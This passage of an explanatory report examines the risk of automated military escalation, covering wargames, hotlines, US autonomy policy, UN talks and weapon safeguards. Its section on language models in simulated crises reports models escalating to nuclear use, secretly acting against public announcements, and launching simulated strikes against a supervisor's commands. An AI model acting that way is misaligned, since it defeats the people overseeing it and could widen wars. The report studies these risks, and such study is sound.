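The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly, so its selling alone was not enough to keep the market falling. The five-second pause seems to have worked because it interrupted the programs' reactions to one another and gave buyers time to return.

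### Why enemies have no trading halt

The exchange could stop all trading in the E-Mini at once, but when firms stopped separately, the market got worse. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices fell sharply, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. Some of these firms then left the market altogether. Each firm had acted sensibly to protect itself, but so few offers remained for some shares that many trades went through at absurd prices, some at a cent or less and others as high as $100,000.

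The exchanges could also undo some of the damage, whereas a military cannot undo a missile strike. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, acknowledges that no central authority controls a battlefield the way an exchange controls trading. It proposes a treaty that would require every country's military AI to pause or scale back attacks when a measure of escalation rises too quickly. The measure might count combatants, fronts and types of weapon. The paper concedes that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying below the limit, but argues that short-term defeats would be better than a wider war. A government losing territory is unlikely to agree. It would also have to trust that the enemy's weapons had paused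 too, and checking that would take far longer than five seconds.

Scharre sees no way to call a timeout in such a war. An essay in Defense One adds that even if people noticed the escalation early, whichever side stopped first would be exposed to attack. But if both systems only retaliate, either government can end the exchange by not replying, because the other side's system then has nothing to retaliate against. Stopping is dangerous if the enemy has another reason to keep attacking, as in the essay's example, where Country A had broken in to steal information. Two governments that both want peace could therefore stop more easily than the essay suggests, provided that somebody notices in time.

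### How much time distance gives

Whether people notice an escalation in time depends partly on how far the weapons have to travel. Suppose two forces 100 km apart use missiles that fly at 300 m/s, and each replies only when a missile lands. One attack and one reply take about 11 minutes, so ten such rounds take nearly two hours. That gives officers time to see what is happening, and they could delay the next reply by a few minutes with little disadvantage if the launchers could survive that long. Two groups of drones 300 m apart, flying at 30 m/s, would complete ten rounds in a little over three minutes.

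Distance gives much less protection if the systems react to a launch instead of an impact. A radar may detect a missile within seconds of its appearance, so both sides could fire several times before anything landed. This is launch on warning applied to ordinary missiles, and it would make a false alarm as dangerous as a real shot. A rule that delays retaliation until impact would slow the exchange, but the first strike could destroy weapons before they were fired.

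Computer attacks have no comparable flight time, which is why Defense One and Scharre worry about them most. But the essay calls tracing an attack and striking back "extremely challenging". People have time to intervene if a system takes hours to identify its attacker, but a system that guesses quickly may retaliate against the wrong country.

Automation could also reduce the pressure to strike first, as Perimeter was meant to do. A commander who trusts an automatic defence to react in time can wait. But if the enemy's machines can destroy his weapons before any person reacts, he has more reason to fire first. The effect therefore depends on whether automation protects a country's own forces more than it threatens the other side's.

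Automating a nuclear threat may also make it more believable, because people have less control over whether it is carried out. Payne, whose crisis simulations appear below, cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest this. Such a threat could discourage a deliberate attack, but it would not prevent an accident, and the reduced human control would make an accident harder to contain.

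### People commanding automated forces

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of "a great deal of hype" about how military AI will transform deterrence. Experiments offer a partial check on such claims. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the American research organisation RAND ran a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems. It reported that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, a widening of the conflict that nobody intended.

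One game can show that players may fall into this trap, but not how often real commanders would. RAND's more revealing finding is that players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve. Handing control to a machine is a convincing way to look determined because it makes backing down harder. Leaders might therefore turn on automatic modes at the point in a crisis when a mistake would do the most harm.

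RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting the signals countries send each other, especially signals of de-escalation. If one side switched to automatic mode to frighten the other into backing down, its machines might not detect that the other side had done so.

### Language models in simulated crises

More recent experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as the players. They can show whether the players tend to answer each move with a stronger one, which is one half of the flash war argument. The other half is that escalation would happen faster than people could stop it. The experiments cannot test this, because the simulation waits for every player before starting the next turn.

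*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training from human feedback escalated most severely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common, and that violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers.

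Those models are now obsolete, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones. Better reasoning did not prevent it, and models launched simulated nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands.

Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could reduce escalation. They repeated the 2024 design with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate readily, and scored each action from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. With the standard settings, the average score per country was 6.37. Making the model's output less random cut the average by up to 48%, to 3.33. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut it by 57%, to 2.76. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

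The standard version averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each simulation, or about six in total across eight countries and ten runs. The de-escalation prompt reduced this to none. That is encouraging, but the six actions could have come from one or two unusual runs. The scores also did not measure whether a country achieved its goals, so a model that surrendered at once could have scored well.

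A larger problem is that one model, given the same instructions, played all eight countries. A real government could make its own system less prone to escalate, but it could not change the enemy's instructions. If the enemy's system replied to every action with 50% more force, the government's system would have to reply with less than two-thirds of the force it received for the exchange to shrink.

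### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models from different companies play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players publicly announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that player knew it was accidental.

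The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached each of three levels of nuclear escalation. Tactical use means limited use of nuclear weapons, short of an all-out exchange.

| Model | Tactical use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three instances. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated two choices that were already extreme, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. These two instances show how little room for error remains once both sides are near the top of the scale, though a person could have made the same choices, and an accident would have been just as disastrous.

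After a nuclear move, which could be anything from a threat to an actual strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. The deadline also limited the number of turns and did not shorten the time for any one decision. With or without advice from a computer, generals may escalate in the same way if they believe that waiting means defeat, as Germany's did in 1914.

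League and Dawson (2026), two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war. They avoided it again when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks came only when the researchers ordered Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

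League and Dawson suggest that the goal may have caused the escalation, rather than a general tendency of the models, but they admit that a few runs of each version cannot prove this. Their players could write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a list, so the list may also have mattered. Repeating the same game hundreds of times would not settle the question, because every run would share the model's biases. League and Dawson propose changing the goal and the form of the moves separately while keeping the model and scenario the same.

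Even if their explanation is right, it would not make military use much safer. Armed forces give their systems objectives, and "settle this dispute on our terms" is close to what a government at war wants. Commanders could at least write limits into the objective, which is easier than retraining a model.

None of these simulations measures what a deployed system would do. The models faced no real consequences, and a real government could put officials between a model's advice and any order. League and Dawson also found that models sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

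### Exchanges between real forces

Drones have already set off several rounds of retaliation between states, but people made the decisions to retaliate. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes an exchange on 10 February 2018 that began when Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israeli leaders then ordered a strike on the base that had launched the drone. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that strike, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russian intervention eventually calmed the exchange. Each round was more serious than the last, as in the booksellers' loop, but leaders had time to decide how to respond.

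The Forge argues that drones encourage such risks because leaders do not expect to lose a pilot. In wargames, Erik Lin-Greenberg found that the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. The two claims are compatible, since drones may make the first provocation more likely but the response to it weaker. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due to begin. The United States instead used cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. The Forge counts this as escalation into a new kind of warfare, but it was less violent than the strike Trump had ordered. An automatic system would have allowed that chance to reconsider only if its designers had built it in.

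The war in Ukraine has put tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, but as of October 2025 it had not tested the flash war argument. Scharre said that month that people controlled most of the drones remotely and that the drones did not coordinate with one another. If an operator has to choose each target, the exchange slows to human speed, however many drones there are.

Malicious software comes closer to automated escalation, because some of it already spreads without further orders. Scharre gave the example of Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet in a series of versions while a task force from governments and companies fought it. The worm copied itself automatically, but people designed each new version, so the contest moved only as fast as programmers could work. Scharre thinks malware that could adapt by itself would be much more dangerous.

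None of these cases involved opposing automated weapons that escalated against each other without human decisions. This is only weak evidence that such weapons would be safe together, because in every case people still chose the targets, ordered the strikes or wrote the next version of the software.

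## What has been done to slow machines down, and does it work?

Governments have relied heavily on agreements and written rules, which help only if people have enough time to act on them or applied them before the fighting began. A hotline between two capitals cannot stop a gun that takes two seconds to fire. Mechanical stops that keep a gun from pointing at a neighboring ship can prevent an accident because nobody has to react.

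### Hotlines and launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, embassy staff could take many hours to send, decode and translate a message between Washington and Moscow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, soon known as the hotline. It carried text rather than speech so that each side had exact words to translate and time to consider its answer.

The hotline suits a crisis lasting days. In the false alarm of November 1979, officers took less than six minutes to conclude that there was no attack, and a leader could hardly have sent a question and received a translated answer in that time. The answer would also have meant little, because a government that had launched a surprise attack would probably deny it. The hotline is more useful after an alarm, when one side has raised the readiness of its forces and needs to explain why.

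In September 1971 the two countries also promised to inform each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects on their warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side judges for itself whether an incident is serious enough to report. Officers who have just dismissed an alarm may see no such risk, and their government is reluctant to disclose a computer fault. Brezhnev sent his letter of complaint about the 1979 alarm five days after it occurred, when newspapers had already reported it.

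A May 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union suits fast warning systems better because officers get the information before a launch triggers an alarm. Each side must tell the other the date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours before it fires a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. With such notice, American officers would have known in March 1980 why Soviet submarines were firing missiles near the Kuril Islands.

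Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the radar operators, and Norway's apparently did not in 1995. Nor can anyone give advance notice of an accidental launch. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce their ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles, such as the one India launched by mistake in 2022. Their armies also have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that nobody had called about the launch.

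The newest channel is for AI. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese announcement refers to AI incidents. An earlier attempt, at talks in Switzerland in 2024, had gone badly, with Chinese delegates treating American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turning to export controls, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports. The two governments were still developing the new channel by 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

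Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Those steps could easily take longer than the seven minutes between Pakistan's detection of the Indian missile and the crash. The channel therefore could not interrupt two programs attacking each other. It could still help a government explain a break-in before the other side ordered a reprisal, since leaders have usually taken hours or days to order one.

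### A promise about nuclear weapons

In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The difference matters because command and control also includes the computers that process warnings. Under the narrower wording, either country could let AI assess whether an attack was under way, as long as a person gave the order to respond.

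The promise would have changed nothing in the false alarms of 1960 to 1983, because people already made the decision. It would rule out a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but Russia did not join the statement. The statement also gives countries no way to check each other's software. Its main value is as a public standard that officials can cite if someone proposes an automatic launch.

### Directive 3000.09

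The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication.

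The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements". The 2012 definition, quoted by FAS, an American science-policy organisation, covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. It clearly fits Patriot's shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003, if Hawley is right that the officer only meant to ready the launchers. It fits Flight 655 less well, because Captain Rogers intended to hit that aircraft but misidentified it.

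To prevent such engagements, the directive requires realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not select new targets. The people who authorise or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

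The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against very fast or massed attacks, a description that fits Phalanx and Patriot's automatic mode. The exemption is defensible because delay is most dangerous against such attacks, but these kinds of weapon have also killed American and allied personnel by mistake. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons at all, even though a flash war could move fastest through computer attacks.

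On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by CSIS, a Washington research organisation. The deadline was 3 September, but the latest revision mentioned in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates from January 2023. CSIS wants the new version to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. If the rules cover only the drone or missile, the software could choose the target and leave a person to do little more than agree.

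Other Pentagon guidance anticipates less human involvement. The military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text envisages systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and that the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

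Enforcement also depends on having staff. In October 2026 Congress's auditors reported that the Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts and had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The auditors surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

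### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sought a contractual guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company had to allow any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). By late October it had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

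The government has since applied its position more widely. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026), Trump's June order directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, and calls for contract terms that prevent a company from disabling a system the military relies on.

Both sides have a reasonable case. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, which a company does not, and a commander cannot safely depend on software that its maker might withdraw. But the maker may know better than its customer where a system is unreliable. Either way, one company's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon can buy from another. The replacement might be no more reliable, and its maker might ask for no limits.

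### The UN talks

An international treaty could in principle bind every supplier and customer at once. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to ban or restrict autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

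On 21 November, the delegates agreed to a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee vote the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

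The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Phalanx and Patriot fire at missiles and aircraft, so they would probably be restricted rather than banned, though much would depend on wording that nobody has agreed on yet. A binding text would not be enough by itself. Hague Convention VIII was binding, but it has never strictly applied in any war.

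### Is a human in the loop a real check?

The directive and the proposed treaty both assume that a person can catch a machine's mistake. Bode and Watts doubt that this is true of many existing air defences. They call human control "meaningless" when the weapon is too fast or complex for an operator to think about what it is doing. They also argue that because at least 89 militaries use such defences, a small human role has come to seem normal without any government openly defending it.

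In their view, real control requires an operator who can abort an attack and who also meets three conditions. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and what its known weaknesses are, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The table applies these three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Understood the equipment's weaknesses? | Knew the wider situation? | Could check the information in time? | Result |
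|---|---|---|---|---|
| American warning officers, June 1980 | Partly | Yes | Yes, against direct sensor data | Rejected the alarm |
| Petrov, 1983 | Yes | Partly | Partly, from satellite images | Rejected the alarm |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Apparently not | No | Yes, by reading the altitude again | Shot down an airliner |
| Patriot crew, March 2003 | No | No | Hardly | Shot down a Tornado |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | No | No | Probably, by calling the carrier | Shot down its own side's jet |

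Two of the three crews that fired could probably have checked, but they did not know they had reason to. A rule that guarantees only a chance to intervene would therefore have missed the main problem. Five well-known cases cannot prove the theory, and the warning officers also had the advantage of being able to wait a few minutes with little consequence. Bode and Watts's study is similarly limited. It examines in detail four systems chosen because each had been involved in a failure, so it cannot show how often crews stopped a mistaken shot.

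Hawley similarly complained that nobody had clearly defined the "positive human control" the Army required. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as vague. The Pentagon can correctly reply that the right amount differs between a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but an inspector still needs a way to tell whether a crew has enough.

One possibility is to measure it. Testers could insert false targets into exercises and count how many the crew rejects in time. If a crew really catches only nine errors in ten, its chance of catching 29 in a row is

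0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047,

or about 5%. A crew that caught all 29 would therefore have given good evidence that it does better than nine in ten. The result would probably flatter the crew, because people who know they are in a test expect errors, while a real operator may watch a screen for months without seeing one.

### When delay costs lives

Adding checks is dangerous if a real attack is coming. Suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve 12 shots, and the other eight missiles get through even if every interceptor hits. Better training might shorten the approval time but cannot eliminate it. This is the best argument for automatic mode, and even Hawley accepts it.

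The Pentagon has begun to treat delay as a risk. In a memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the danger of waiting for counter-drone weapons against the danger of using them. The memo sets a ten-day target for legal reviews, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, and does not change the rules on when to fire. This approach makes sense for a base with no defence against drones, such as one that lacks the right radar, but it is riskier when a weapon has faults that only a long test would reveal.

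The argument that human approval takes too long applies to stopping an incoming missile, but much less to a reprisal, which can usually wait a day. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 follows this distinction, since it covers only the defence of a ship, a base or similar assets. A commander can also keep control without approving each shot, for instance by allowing automatic fire for ten minutes in one direction.

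### Limits built into the weapon

Restricting where a weapon may fire would have prevented several of the accidents described earlier, including the one that killed the navigator of USS *Iwo Jima*. The evidence comes from reconstructing accidents, not from comparing weapons with and without the limit, but the physical reasoning is simple.

A line on a map does not protect anyone if the crew or the computer ignores it. Flight 655 was inside its airway when *Vincennes* fired. A forbidden zone in the software would be harder to ignore, but it would work only if the weapon knew which way it was facing. On the Iranian launcher that shot down Flight 752, whose radar was misaligned by 105°, a protected zone 10 km away would have shifted by

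2 × 10 × sin(52.5°) ≈ 15.9 km,

so the airliner might have been outside it on the screen.

Some evidence also supports time limits. If the crew at Dhahran in 1991 had restarted their Patriot battery every eight hours, it could have kept track of the Scud. A time limit also reduces how many wrong shots a faulty weapon can fire, although it doesn't prevent the first one. Pauses are harder to arrange between enemies than in financial markets, because enemies have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt trading.

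Keeping a weapon on standby helps only if preparing it and releasing it are separate acts, and for the Patriot units of 2003 they were not. The Army's later Weapon Safe setting separates them, but there is little public evidence of how it performs in combat. The Soviet settings that physically blocked a nuclear launch in peacetime applied the same idea more strongly. No false alarm led to a launch, but as far as is known, no one tried to order a launch, so the block was never tested.

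Weapons that switch themselves off have the longest history. Many modern torpedoes shut down if they turn too far off course, which addresses the fault that sank USS *Tang* more directly than a minimum running distance did. The convention that hosts the UN talks has had numerical limits for certain anti-personnel landmines since 1996. At least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Inspectors can test a mine against these limits, whereas they have no way to test a weapon for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

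Weapons may perform better on a test range than in war. In southern Lebanon in 2006, Israel used bomblets with a self-destruct fuse that had failed only about 1 or 2% of the time in tests. Specialists who examined the ground afterwards estimated that 5 to 10% had failed to explode. At 10%, a strike with 1,000 bomblets leaves about 100 unexploded on the ground, where a farmer or a child may find them years later.
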